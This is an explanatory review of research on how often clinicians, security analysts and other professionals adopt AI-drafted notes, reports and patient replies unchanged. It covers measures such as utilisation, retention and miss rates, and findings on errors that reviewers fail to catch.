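# How often professionals adopt AI drafts unchanged, and who is responsible for the result

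## What counts as adopting AI output without revision, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft documents that trained people used to write alone, including records of medical consultations, replies to patients' questions, comments on pupils' essays, court briefs, and reports on suspected computer intrusions. In most of these settings, a person must approve the text before it takes effect, and can edit it first or discard it and start again. Someone who approves the draft exactly as it came has adopted the AI output without revision.

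How often professionals adopt AI drafts unchanged matters for both safety and responsibility. Employers rely on reviewers to catch the AI's errors, but a reviewer who approves a draft without reading it catches none and still has their name on the result.

### From draft to signature

A draft here is any text, grade or recommendation that an AI system produces for a person to approve, change or discard. Perhaps the most familiar example is the AI scribe in medicine, which listens to a consultation and writes a visit note that the physician then reviews, modifies and approves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine in a pilot at the University of California, Davis.

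Workplaces differ in what prompts an AI draft. Software for patient messages may draft a reply before anyone asks for one. Elsewhere, a person requests each draft, so the count includes only the cases that person thought suitable. Two studies can therefore both report a share "of drafts" but measure quite different things.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The **utilisation rate** is the share of drafts offered, or of replies sent, in which the person started from the AI draft. The same rate can mean very different things depending on the denominator. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024, and reports a rate of 19.4%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If 19.4%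 is a share of all drafts, nearly every reply sent began as an AI draft, but if it is a share of replies sent, clinicians wrote about four in five replies without starting from the draft.

The **unedited acceptance rate** is the share of drafts that take effect unchanged. Here too, the denominator may be all drafts or only those that people used, and a rate reported without its denominator is nearly useless.

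The **retention score** is meant to capture how much of a draft's wording survives in the final text. In the Davis pilot the scribe's vendor calculated it for each note as follows:

retention = 1 − (word-level edits ÷ words in the final text)

Word-level edits are additions, substitutions and deletions. Suppose a physician receives a 200-word note, deletes 40 words, substitutes 10 and adds 10. The final note has 170 words and the physician made 60 edits, so retention is 1 − 60/170, or about 65%. But 150 of the draft's 200 words survived, which is 75%, and those 150 words make up 88% of the final note. All three percentages correctly describe the same edits. The retention formula can also give a negative result when someone cuts more than half of a draft. Trimming 300 words to 100, with no other change, gives 1 − 200/100, or −100%, although every remaining word came from the AI.

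*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment in which people edited scientific abstracts, measures revision by the number of single-character changes between the original and the edited version. By this measure, substituting a long word generally counts as a larger edit than substituting a short one, regardless of how much either changes the meaning.

The **miss rate** is the share of wrong drafts whose error the reviewer fails to correct. Unlike the other quantities it concerns content, so nobody can calculate it from a comparison of two texts alone. Somebody has to know which drafts were wrong. Multiplied by the frequency of errors in the drafts, it gives the **residual error rate**, the share of final outputs that still carry an AI error after review:

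residual error rate = draft error rate × miss rate

### A thousand drafts

A hypothetical example shows how much these numbers can differ. A clinic's software offers 1,000 drafts. Staff use 400 of them and send 100 of those verbatim. Of the 400 used drafts, 5% contain an error, and reviewers miss 40% of the errors.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
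| Unedited acceptance, of all drafts | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Unedited acceptance, of drafts used | 100 ÷ 400 | 25% |
| Draft error rate, of drafts used | 20 ÷ 400 | 5% |
| Miss rate | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |
| Residual error rate, of drafts used | 8 ÷ 400 | 2% |

A vendor could truthfully report that staff send only one draft in ten unchanged, while a critic could report one in four by counting only the drafts that staff used. Neither figure reveals much about the eight wrong messages that reached someone, because the table doesn't show how those messages were produced. All eight could be among the 100 sent verbatim or among the 300 that a person edited.

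Dividing the error rate after review by the error rate before it gives an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers miss. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical records, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. If both percentages measure the same thing, the implied miss rate is 7.8 ÷ 63.6, or roughly 12%. It would be rash to apply this figure to notes written by a language model, because a language model's mistakes usually come in fluent sentences, whereas a garbled word in a transcript tends to look wrong.

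### What a similarity score leaves out

Researchers who study real workplaces seldom know which AI drafts were wrong, so they compare the drafts with the final texts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the method of comparison. The study took place in a large university's security operations centre, which watches the university's networks for intrusions. Analysts there work through automated alerts, decide whether each one marks a real attack, and close the ticket with a report under their own name. The researchers built an AI assistant called the Companion, which queried the logs and outside reputation services and drafted the report. They then compared the draft with the filed report for 108 tickets that six experienced analysts had put through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026.

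The median reuse score was 96.7%, but the mean was 85.5% because the scores fall into two groups, with 59 tickets at 95% or above and 28 below 75%. Analysts filed the draft text verbatim on 35 of the 108 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on the remaining 10. The unedited acceptance rate was therefore 32%. This is arguably more informative than the median reuse score, which alone would suggest that analysts took nearly everything.

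The 10 reports that analysts wrote from scratch had a median reuse score of 51.3%, because any two accounts of the same incident will name the same addresses, machines and alert signatures. A score of 50% therefore does not show that half the draft survived.

Banstola and colleagues used the token set ratio, a function from the text-comparison library RapidFuzz. According to the library's documentation, the function returns 100 whenever the words of one text are a subset of the words of the other, so deleting words alone does not lower the score. The draft that someone trimmed from 300 words to 100, which scored minus 100% on the scribe vendor's formula, would score 100 here. So would a report in which an analyst's only change was from "no evidence of malware" to "evidence of malware".

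This matters because the analysts' most consequential edits were deletions. On 34 tickets they deleted the Companion's recommended action, such as isolating a machine, and filed the report with no action. Median reuse on those tickets was 94.2%, against 97.2% where the recommendation stood, so a text comparison barely shows when people keep a system's prose but reject its judgment. Banstola and colleagues therefore measured adoption of the text, the verdict and the recommendation separately. Some or all of the draft's text reached the final report on 91% of tickets, but the analyst agreed with the Companion's verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%.

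These percentages cover only the tickets that analysts chose to bring to the Companion, and they may well have picked the ones they expected it to handle. Analysts used it on almost none of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks and on 47.9% over the last four. The study also gives no miss rate, because nobody independent reworked the tickets, and a wrong verdict that the analyst shared would look the same in these records as a right one. The paper presents as reassuring an episode in which the Companion invented a suspicious web address and the analyst caught it by asking where the address had come from, but one catch is weak evidence of vigilance.

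Standard wording can also inflate the apparent overlap. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts responses to public tenders, in which companies answer a buyer's questions on the buyer's own forms. On one tender, a human editor worked from the system's draft, and a direct comparison of the two completed documents gave an overlap of 38.8%. But 26% of the human document, counted in runs of ten words, also appeared in the blank form. Much of the apparent reuse was the buyer's own questions and instructions.

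With that boilerplate excluded, 20.5% of the editor's answer text came from the draft, and 7.9% of the draft's answer text remained in the editor's version. Both percentages measure largely the same shared passages, but the second is lower because the draft was evidently much longer than what the editor submitted. Median retention per answer was 1.2%, the mean was 8.7%, and no answer kept more than half of its draft. Pricing answers kept none of the draft text, mostly because the system had left placeholders there for a person to fill in.

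Yu and colleagues also had a proper baseline, which the security study lacked. The company had written its response to another tender before the system existed. Outside the form's own wording, that response and the system's later attempt shared eight ten-word runs, which rounds to 0.0% of the system's text. Overlap on this measure is therefore good evidence of copying, whereas a 50% token score is not. The low retention still comes from one editor and one tender, and Yu and colleagues work for the company that funded the system, so the result is weak evidence of how other people treat other drafts. The method is more useful than the result because it excludes the template's wording and checks how much two independently written texts overlap.

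### Reading and editing are separate acts

Even a study that identified exactly which drafts went out unchanged would not show whether anyone had read them first.

Research on machine translation met this problem earlier, because translators have long been paid to correct machine output. *Evaluating MT Systems* (2022) describes how a translator reads the output alongside the source text, works out what it means and decides what to change before typing any edits. *Time Is Effort* (2025), which reviews this literature, separates technical effort (the edits themselves) from cognitive effort and from time. An edit count measures only technical effort. A correct draft still has to be read in full even though it needs no edits, so a large number of unedited texts can come from a careful reviewer with a good system or a careless reviewer with a bad one.

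The two reviewers differ in whether they verify the draft, meaning that they check it against another source, such as the recording, the patient's record or the cited case. Verification often leaves no trace in the text. The security analysts hardly used the Companion until its drafts came with screenshots of the pages it had consulted. An analyst who looks at a screenshot, sees that the claim holds and files the draft unchanged produces the same report as one who attaches the screenshot without looking at it.

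Timing is a limited measure of whether anyone read the draft. The median interval between loading a ticket into the Companion and closing it was 11.5 minutes, but the intervals included time spent on other alerts and shift changes, and the longest was about five days. A long interval therefore does not prove that anyone read the draft, though a very short one may show that nobody could have.

Edits are no better as evidence that someone checked the draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 AI-drafted notes that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine had changed. In one, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" and the clinician wrote "500 mg". Replacing those two words in a 300-word note would leave retention above 99%, yet it may be the only edit that mattered. A clinician who turns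 paragraphs into bullet points and replaces everyday words with medical ones can lower retention steeply and still leave a wrong dose in the note. The study did not check whether the final notes were correct, so it shows what clinicians change but not how much they miss.

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, a companion study, found that clinicians edit drafts to fit the norms of their specialty and to withstand scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers, as well as to correct errors. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the draft leaves it out, every sentence in the draft may still be correct, and a clinician may edit them all without restoring the missing symptom.

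Planting errors in AI drafts and checking whether reviewers correct them measures the miss rate directly. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. With 20 physicians, 35% to 45% is seven to nine people per draft. If both ranges cover the same four drafts, then for each error at least four physicians edited the reply but still let the error through. Counting only unedited drafts would misclassify these physicians as careful reviewers.

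Failures of this kind may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists know the effect mainly from systems that recommend a single decision. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) says that how the effect carries over to a system that writes the whole account of a consultation is an open empirical question. Live deployments cannot easily answer it because, unlike in experiments with planted errors, nobody has a list of the errors to check against. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, in which the common measures were edit distance and message length.

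## How often do clinicians sign AI-written visit notes unchanged?

Physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis left 143 of 960 AI-drafted visit notes, or 14.9%, entirely unedited. In a much larger Swedish dataset, the share could be anywhere from zero to about 40%, because the researchers could not see what happened to the notes after they left the scribe's software.

### The Davis pilot

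The pilot ran in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered, most of them in family or internal medicine, and they used the scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, Taylor and colleagues could obtain note-by-note edit data from the vendor for only 960 of these. Family practice and internal medicine supplied 935 of the 960, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) 21 and paediatrics four. Physicians edited all 25 otolaryngology and paediatrics notes but left 15.3% of the family practice and internal medicine notes unchanged.

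In the median note, physicians changed 9.0% of the words, or 27 words in a 300-word note. They changed at most 2.5% of the words in a quarter of the notes and at least 21.9% in another quarter.

Individual physicians differed far more than that. One changed only 1.9% of the words on average, or about six words in 300, and so signed the scribe's text almost as it stood. Another changed 69.3%, using the scribe for little more than an outline. All the physicians were early adopters who chose to try the tool, so colleagues who receive it later may have different habits.

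### Serious errors in the drafts

The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own clinics, recording whether the scribe had left something out, made something up, misreported something from the visit, or worded the note in a way that could lead to unfair treatment. They scored each fault from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The most common fault was leaving something out, in 18% of drafts, followed by making something up, in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician found at least one error with a score of 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. One of these drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

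If physicians were as likely to leave a draft unedited when it had a serious error as when it didn't, about 0.8% of notes (5.3% × 14.9%), or roughly 60 of the pilot's 7,545, would be both seriously wrong and unedited. That assumption is doubtful. The estimate uses the unedited share as the miss rate in the formula for residual errors.

A physician who notices an unwanted instruction to start aspirin will almost certainly delete it, so among the errors that physicians noticed, the overlap should be well below 0.8% and perhaps close to zero. But the 5.3% includes only noticed errors. The raters were the same physicians who had to catch the errors in practice, and they relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours afterwards. The errors they missed while rating are also the kind most likely to survive into the signed note.

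The difficulty of the visit probably matters too. A long consultation about several conditions leaves more room for the AI scribe to make errors than a brief follow-up does, and gives the physician more to rewrite, so the signed note would overlap less with the draft.

Taylor and colleagues report the ratings and the edits separately, so the two percentages allow any overlap from zero to 5.3%. Matching ratings to edits note by note would give the exact overlap, and the team is looking into correlating them as Davis extends the scribe to more clinics. Even an exact figure would leave out the errors that remained in notes the physician edited.

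### 138,196 Swedish notes without a recorded edit

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026) analysed a scribe made by the Stockholm company Tandem Health and used by Capio, a large healthcare provider in Sweden. The scribe generated 376,596 notes between April 2024 and October 2025, and the software recorded no edits in 138,196 (36.7%) of them.

The paper's discussion, however, gives the share as approximately 42% of all generated notes, not 36.7%, and does not explain the difference. The 42% figure matches a separate comparison in the paper, in which 42.4% of notes from clinicians' first two months with the scribe had no recorded edit, against 41.2% of later notes. No weighted average of those two percentages can equal 36.7%, so the comparison must use a different set of notes or a different way of averaging.

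The count may also include some notes that a clinician edited. The abstract describes the 138,196 notes as those with an editing time of zero. Sanmark defines editing time as the interval between the first and last recorded edit, so a note with exactly one recorded edit would also have an editing time of zero.

In follow-ups with users, the researchers learned of at least three things that happened to these notes. Some clinicians transferred the draft to the patient's medical record and left it unchanged. Some transferred it and then edited it there, where the scribe's software does not register changes. Others abandoned the draft and wrote the note from scratch. All three appear in the data as a generated note with no edits, so the data cannot distinguish a draft that was useless to the clinician from one that may have been perfect.

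Tandem's logs, which record each transfer, would identify the abandoned drafts, and the medical record's own logs would show any later edits, but the researchers had neither. According to the paper, the transfer data were missing because of a decision about what to extract, not because of privacy law or a contract, and future work could recover them. Until then, 36.7% (or 42%) is only an upper limit on the share of generated notes that clinicians adopted unchanged.

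The same gap makes it hard to tell whether clinicians checked notes less as they grew used to the scribe. The share of unedited notes hardly moved after the first two months, and median editing time for edited notes stayed at about 84 seconds. This seems reassuring, since one would expect the unedited share to rise if clinicians stopped checking. But they may also have abandoned fewer drafts as they learned to use the tool, which could have offset a rise in drafts accepted unread.

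Tandem and Capio initiated the study together. Three of the six authors work for Tandem, including its chief executive, who holds shares, and the lead author, Enni Sanmark, is married to one of the other two Tandem employees. The paper states that the company had no role in the statistical analysis and that an author without ties to the vendor performed all of it, yet its list of contributions also credits a Tandem employee with formal analysis. The main analysis excluded unedited notes and gave a median editing time of 93 seconds. Counting those notes as zero seconds would have lowered the median to little more than 20, so this choice, at least, did not favor the product.

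Tandem's scribe also differs from most in American clinics in that it counts as a class I medical device under European Union rules, and clinicians cannot transfer a note to the medical record until a mandatory review period has passed. Site managers can monitor how often their staff edit and transfer notes. The paper does not give the length of the review period or compare notes written with and without it. The delay prevents clinicians from signing a draft as soon as it appears, but it does not ensure that they read it.

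### Which parts clinicians change

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. The data cover 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians, from December 2023 to April 2025. The researchers used a dictionary that pairs lay expressions with clinical equivalents, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", and counted both kinds of term before and after editing.

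Clinicians mostly shortened the AI drafts rather than replacing lay terms with clinical ones. Lay terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%. Cho and colleagues found only 7,576 cases in which a clinician removed a lay term and added its clinical equivalent in the same section, about 1% of all the lay terms that clinicians deleted. The most common of these swaps were minor, such as "therapy" to "treatment".

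| Section of the note | Share of all sections | Lay terms deleted | Clinical terms added per section | Share of lay-to-clinical swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 48.6% | 43.5% | 5.0 | 39.3% |
| Assessment and plan | 34.2% | 34.7% | 9.2 | 59.3% |
| Results | 9.6% | 73.1% | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| Physical exam | 7.7% | 59.4% | 2.2 | 0.8% |

The history of present illness records the patient's account of the problem, and the assessment and plan gives the diagnosis and treatment. Clinicians kept the largest share of the draft's lay wording in the assessment and plan, but they also added the most clinical terms there. Although this is only a count of vocabulary, the additions are somewhat encouraging, because a wrong instruction in the plan, like the aspirin at Davis, can lead directly to wrong treatment.

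A related Irvine study, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), looked at the content of passages that clinicians had replaced. Clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it, which means the drafts were often worded more firmly than the clinician was willing to sign.

Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 clinicians by how much they edited. Most (175) edited moderately and left 5.5% of their sections with no change. Another 28 edited heavily and left 1.7%. The remaining four changed nothing in any section. Specialty did not significantly explain the differences. "No change" appears to mean no change in the number of dictionary terms, so a section in which the clinician corrected only a number would count as unchanged. The true share of untouched sections is therefore probably lower.

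Even so, 5.5% is well below the 14.9% at Davis, and Davis counted whole notes, which stay unedited only if every section does. Selection may explain part of the gap. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), which draws on the same Irvine pilot, reports that clinicians choose which of up to four drafted sections to insert. A clinician can therefore reject a poor section without editing it, and the comparison covers only the inserted sections.

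### What clinicians report

Clinicians' estimates are broadly in line with the Davis edit data. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, surveyed clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health during a pilot from December 2024 to February 2025. The clinicians judged that 104 of 494 notes (21.1%) needed no edits and that 413 (84%), including those 104, needed edits to less than a quarter of the content. At Davis, where edits were measured by software, three-quarters of notes had changes to 21.9% of the words or fewer.

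The 494 notes are about 2% of the more than 25,600 that the Hawaii pilot produced. The survey also recorded whether clinicians thought a note needed editing, so a clinician who missed an error would report that no edit was necessary. The 21.1% therefore includes both correct drafts and drafts with errors that the clinician missed.

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians repeatedly mentioned substantial editing and proofreading of AI drafts, which sometimes cancelled out the time saved.

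### How good is an unedited note?

If a clinician signs a draft unchanged, the patient's record is only as good as the draft. Ashok Reddy and colleagues tested the quality of AI drafts for the US Veterans Health Administration and published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), an announcement from Reddy's university. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, gave the notes a total score out of 50, based on ten qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

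The human notes scored higher in all five cases. Federal Practitioner reports that the widest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the AI scribes 20.3. The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits had speakers with accents, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. The gaps were wider with noise and masks.

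These scores are hard to reconcile with the Davis ratings, in which 68% of drafts received a perfect score, partly because the two scales measure different things. The Davis physicians looked only for errors that might cause harm, while the Veterans raters also marked notes down for being badly organised or unhelpful. The Davis physicians were also rating a single product that they had volunteered to use. The Veterans averages cover 11 undisclosed products, and one or two very poor scribes could have pulled them down, but the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for any single vendor.

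The human notes in the Veterans test may also have been unusually good, because their writers worked from a recording and had no clinic to run. Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found only a modestly higher average score for physician-written notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, and the AI notes scored higher, with 37.06 points out of 40 against 34.6. Their advantage was mainly in thoroughness and organisation, and they scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5), so a higher total does not make a note safer to sign unread.

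The Davis physicians may also have overlooked errors. A 2025 study of five AI scribes, led by Taylor N. Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, found about three errors per case that could have caused moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. The Davis physicians listed 142 errors of any severity in 356 notes, or 0.4 per note. Different products and harder cases could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. If the Davis drafts contained many more serious errors than the physicians reported, the estimate of 0.8% could be far too low.

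Omissions are the most likely errors in notes that clinicians sign unchanged. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in healthcare at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes can document only what someone says aloud. If a physician feels a lump but doesn't mention it, the draft will leave it out.

The Veterans study tested only raw drafts, and Anderson said that no current research examined the quality of the edited note that goes into the patient's chart. The Irvine researchers have the edited notes but have so far studied only their wording. Nobody has therefore measured how much clinicians' edits narrow the gap between AI and human notes. The Department of Veterans Affairs is nevertheless already extending AI scribes towards all its facilities in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026).

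Signing a draft unchanged may also do harm that better error counts would not capture. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that writing a note is part of clinical reasoning, because summarising a visit requires the clinician to decide what matters and test the diagnosis against it. They cite a system that drafts assessments of patients before anaesthesia, where experts judged that about one draft in six would negatively affect clinical decisions. Even when a draft is accurate, a physician who approves it after a quick read may miss a poorly fitting diagnosis that they would have noticed while writing the note themselves.

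## How often do clinicians send AI-drafted replies to patients, and do they catch the errors?

Clinicians in two American health systems started about one in five replies from an AI draft, while physicians at a Dutch hospital did so for 58% of their replies. When primary care physicians reviewed drafts in which researchers had planted errors, they failed to correct about two-thirds of the errors. A reply goes straight to the patient, unlike a visit note, and the patient may act on it the same day.

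### The draft in the inbox

Patients of most large health systems can message their clinicians through an online portal linked to the medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 American studies of AI-drafted replies to these messages, but only seven were conducted in live patient record systems. All seven used record software from the company Epic and drafts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

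The University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands used the same combination, which Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. A smaller model sorts each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), and each category has its own instructions for GPT-4. The software adds the message and details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and current medication, and GPT-4 writes a draft.

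The clinician sees the patient's message and the draft together and can start with the draft or a blank reply. At Groningen, clinicians could not send a draft directly from that screen, but those who chose the draft could presumably still send it unchanged. Whether anyone read it first can matter legally, because California waives its AI notice for patient messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

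Utilisation rates usually measure how often clinicians click "start with draft". The click comes before any editing, so a clinician who then deletes the entire draft still counts as a user.

### Three pilots with three denominators

Stanford Health Care ran an early five-week pilot in July and August 2023 with 162 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians. When a draft was available, clinicians used it 20% of the time on average, but this figure counts each clinician equally, however many messages they answered. The average clinician sent 59.4 replies that had a draft available and used the draft for 8.6 of them, or 14%. A quarter of all replies had no draft, mostly because the software skipped messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Clinicians used drafts for only about 11% of all replies.

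New York's 19.4% is probably a share of replies rather than of all drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, an announcement from the university that led the study, gives the denominator as cases where a draft was shown. It also compares response times for replies that began from a draft and replies written from scratch, which would be an odd comparison if almost every reply had begun as a draft. If the 19.4% is a share of replies, clinicians used only about 4% of all the drafts the software produced (19.4% of the 20% that belonged to answered messages).

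At Groningen, 100 physicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies between March and June 2024 and chose the draft for 529 of them (58%). But only 227 of those 529 replies matched the draft by at least 10% on BLEU-1, a measure of shared words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some physicians clicked on the draft by accident and then removed it. Counting only the 227 gives a utilisation rate of 25%, much closer to the American figures.

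That correction probably goes too far. The paper also reports ROUGE-1, which it defines as the percentage of words that match between the draft and the reply. The 302 drafts that physicians had supposedly discarded scored a median of 58%, against 16% when physicians started from a blank reply. The typical draft had 50 words and the typical reply 37, so a 58% match would mean about 29 shared words, far more than a tenth of either text. The two scores are hard to reconcile, and many of the 302 replies may well have kept a good part of the draft. The true share of replies that did so probably lies between 25% and 58%.

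| Site and period | Clinicians | Reported rate | Denominator | Rate counted another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% | Each clinician's replies with a draft available, averaged over clinicians | 11% of all replies |
| New York, October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% | Cases where a draft was shown | About 4% of all drafts, if 19.4% is a share of replies |
| Groningen, March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% | All replies sent | 25%, counting only replies with at least a 10% match |

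### Other reasons the rates differ

Groningen gave access only to clinicians who had completed an e-learning course, so its participants were probably keener on the tool than average. They also had far fewer messages to answer, about nine each in 16 weeks, compared with 79 each in five weeks at Stanford, so they may have had more patience with each draft.

Use of the drafts also varied by specialty and role. At Groningen, neurologists chose the draft for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%, although the model had the same instructions for every specialty. At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care averaged 44%, compared with 15% for the physicians and advanced practice clinicians who worked alongside them.

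Better instructions to the model may raise utilisation, but the evidence is mixed. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined the prompts, particularly among physicians. Staff were also becoming more familiar with the tool, which could explain part of the rise. Hu and colleagues describe another pilot, led by Afshar, in which new prompts reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings from physicians but left utilisation unchanged. Utilisation in that pilot was 17.5% overall and reached 35.8% at a later follow-up, but by then 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians, so the increase may be due to the change in users.

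The drafts also differed between countries. To comply with European medical device rules, Groningen instructed the model not to give medical advice. The 58% therefore shows little about how willing physicians are to pass on medical advice from an AI system.

The drafts saved little time. At Groningen, physicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 53 seconds from last opening the message to starting their reply, against 34 seconds for those who started blank. They then spent 14 seconds less writing, and the total was almost the same (153 against 157 seconds). In New York, replies started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, against 355 for the others, but clinicians chose when to use a draft and may have picked the easier messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC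 San Diego Health, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and no change in the time spent replying. The extra reading is mildly reassuring because it suggests that physicians do look at the drafts, including those they don't use.

### How much editing would a draft need?

Clinicians may not use a draft because it differs too much from what they want to write. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (July 2026) tried to measure this difference with messages from Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in the United States. They used almost all of their 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians to train models, and tested the drafts on a few hundred messages.

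For each test message, a language model compared the AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, to estimate how much of the draft could stay and how much of the reply the draft already covered. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, an estimated 20% of the draft could stay, and the draft covered an estimated 43% of the reply. Producing the clinician's reply from the draft would therefore mean deleting four-fifths of the draft and adding more than half of the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two shares into a score of 26%, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

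However, no clinician edited these drafts. The paper states that the hospital network does not allow the models to be used on live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news article about the study, says the portal already uses AI to draft replies. The score measures how much a draft differs from a reply a clinician wrote independently. Clinicians have little reason to turn an acceptable draft into the exact message they would otherwise have written, so they could edit much less in practice.

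A draft can score low without being bad. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, using 40 of the test messages, the score was only 24%. Clinicians evidently answer the same message quite differently, and the best AI drafts came about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's reply did.

In the study, three small models used without further adaptation asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Someone who checked that draft only for false statements could easily have approved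 it without noticing the missing question.

Newer systems may produce drafts that need less editing. The pilots at Stanford and Groningen both used GPT-4, now an old model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and judged that drafts from two models managed by their own institution needed less editing than Epic's. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations.

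### How often do drafts go out unchanged?

According to Hu and colleagues, clinicians in the Afshar pilot used only 2.6% of the AI drafts with minimal edits or none, a rare figure from live use. If the pilot's 17.5% utilisation rate is a share of the same drafts, about one in seven of the drafts that clinicians used went out with little or no change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise describes a near-universal need for edits in live pilots.

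Doctors edited much less in an experiment where they had to work from the draft. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery. In the part of the study where the surgeons could edit the AI's text directly, they changed 34 of 144 drafts and accepted the other 76% unedited.

They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer and 50.2 seconds on the ones they edited, which implies about 21 seconds on each unedited answer. That is enough time to read the question and a draft of about 60 words once, but hardly enough to look anything up.

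Other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each answer had been produced, still rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. They rarely rated an answer as harmful, doing so seven times for the AI-assisted answers and 14 times for the surgeons' own. However, these were general questions with no patient's record to check, and accepting a draft did not always mean agreeing with it. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he accepted a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

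### Four planted errors

In the 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in and around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which had planted errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

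These errors call for different kinds of checking. A physician could spot the misspelling by reading the draft, but would need to know the current guidance to catch the vaccination error. In the other two cases, the warning signs were in the patient's message. A physician who read the message closely and formed their own view before reading the draft would have had a good chance of noticing them, but one who only checked whether the draft sounded sensible might have missed them.

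According to the PcMED Project, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four wrong drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Each error got past 13 to 15 of the physicians, including the 35% to 45% who sent the draft unedited, and five noticed the ketoacidosis.

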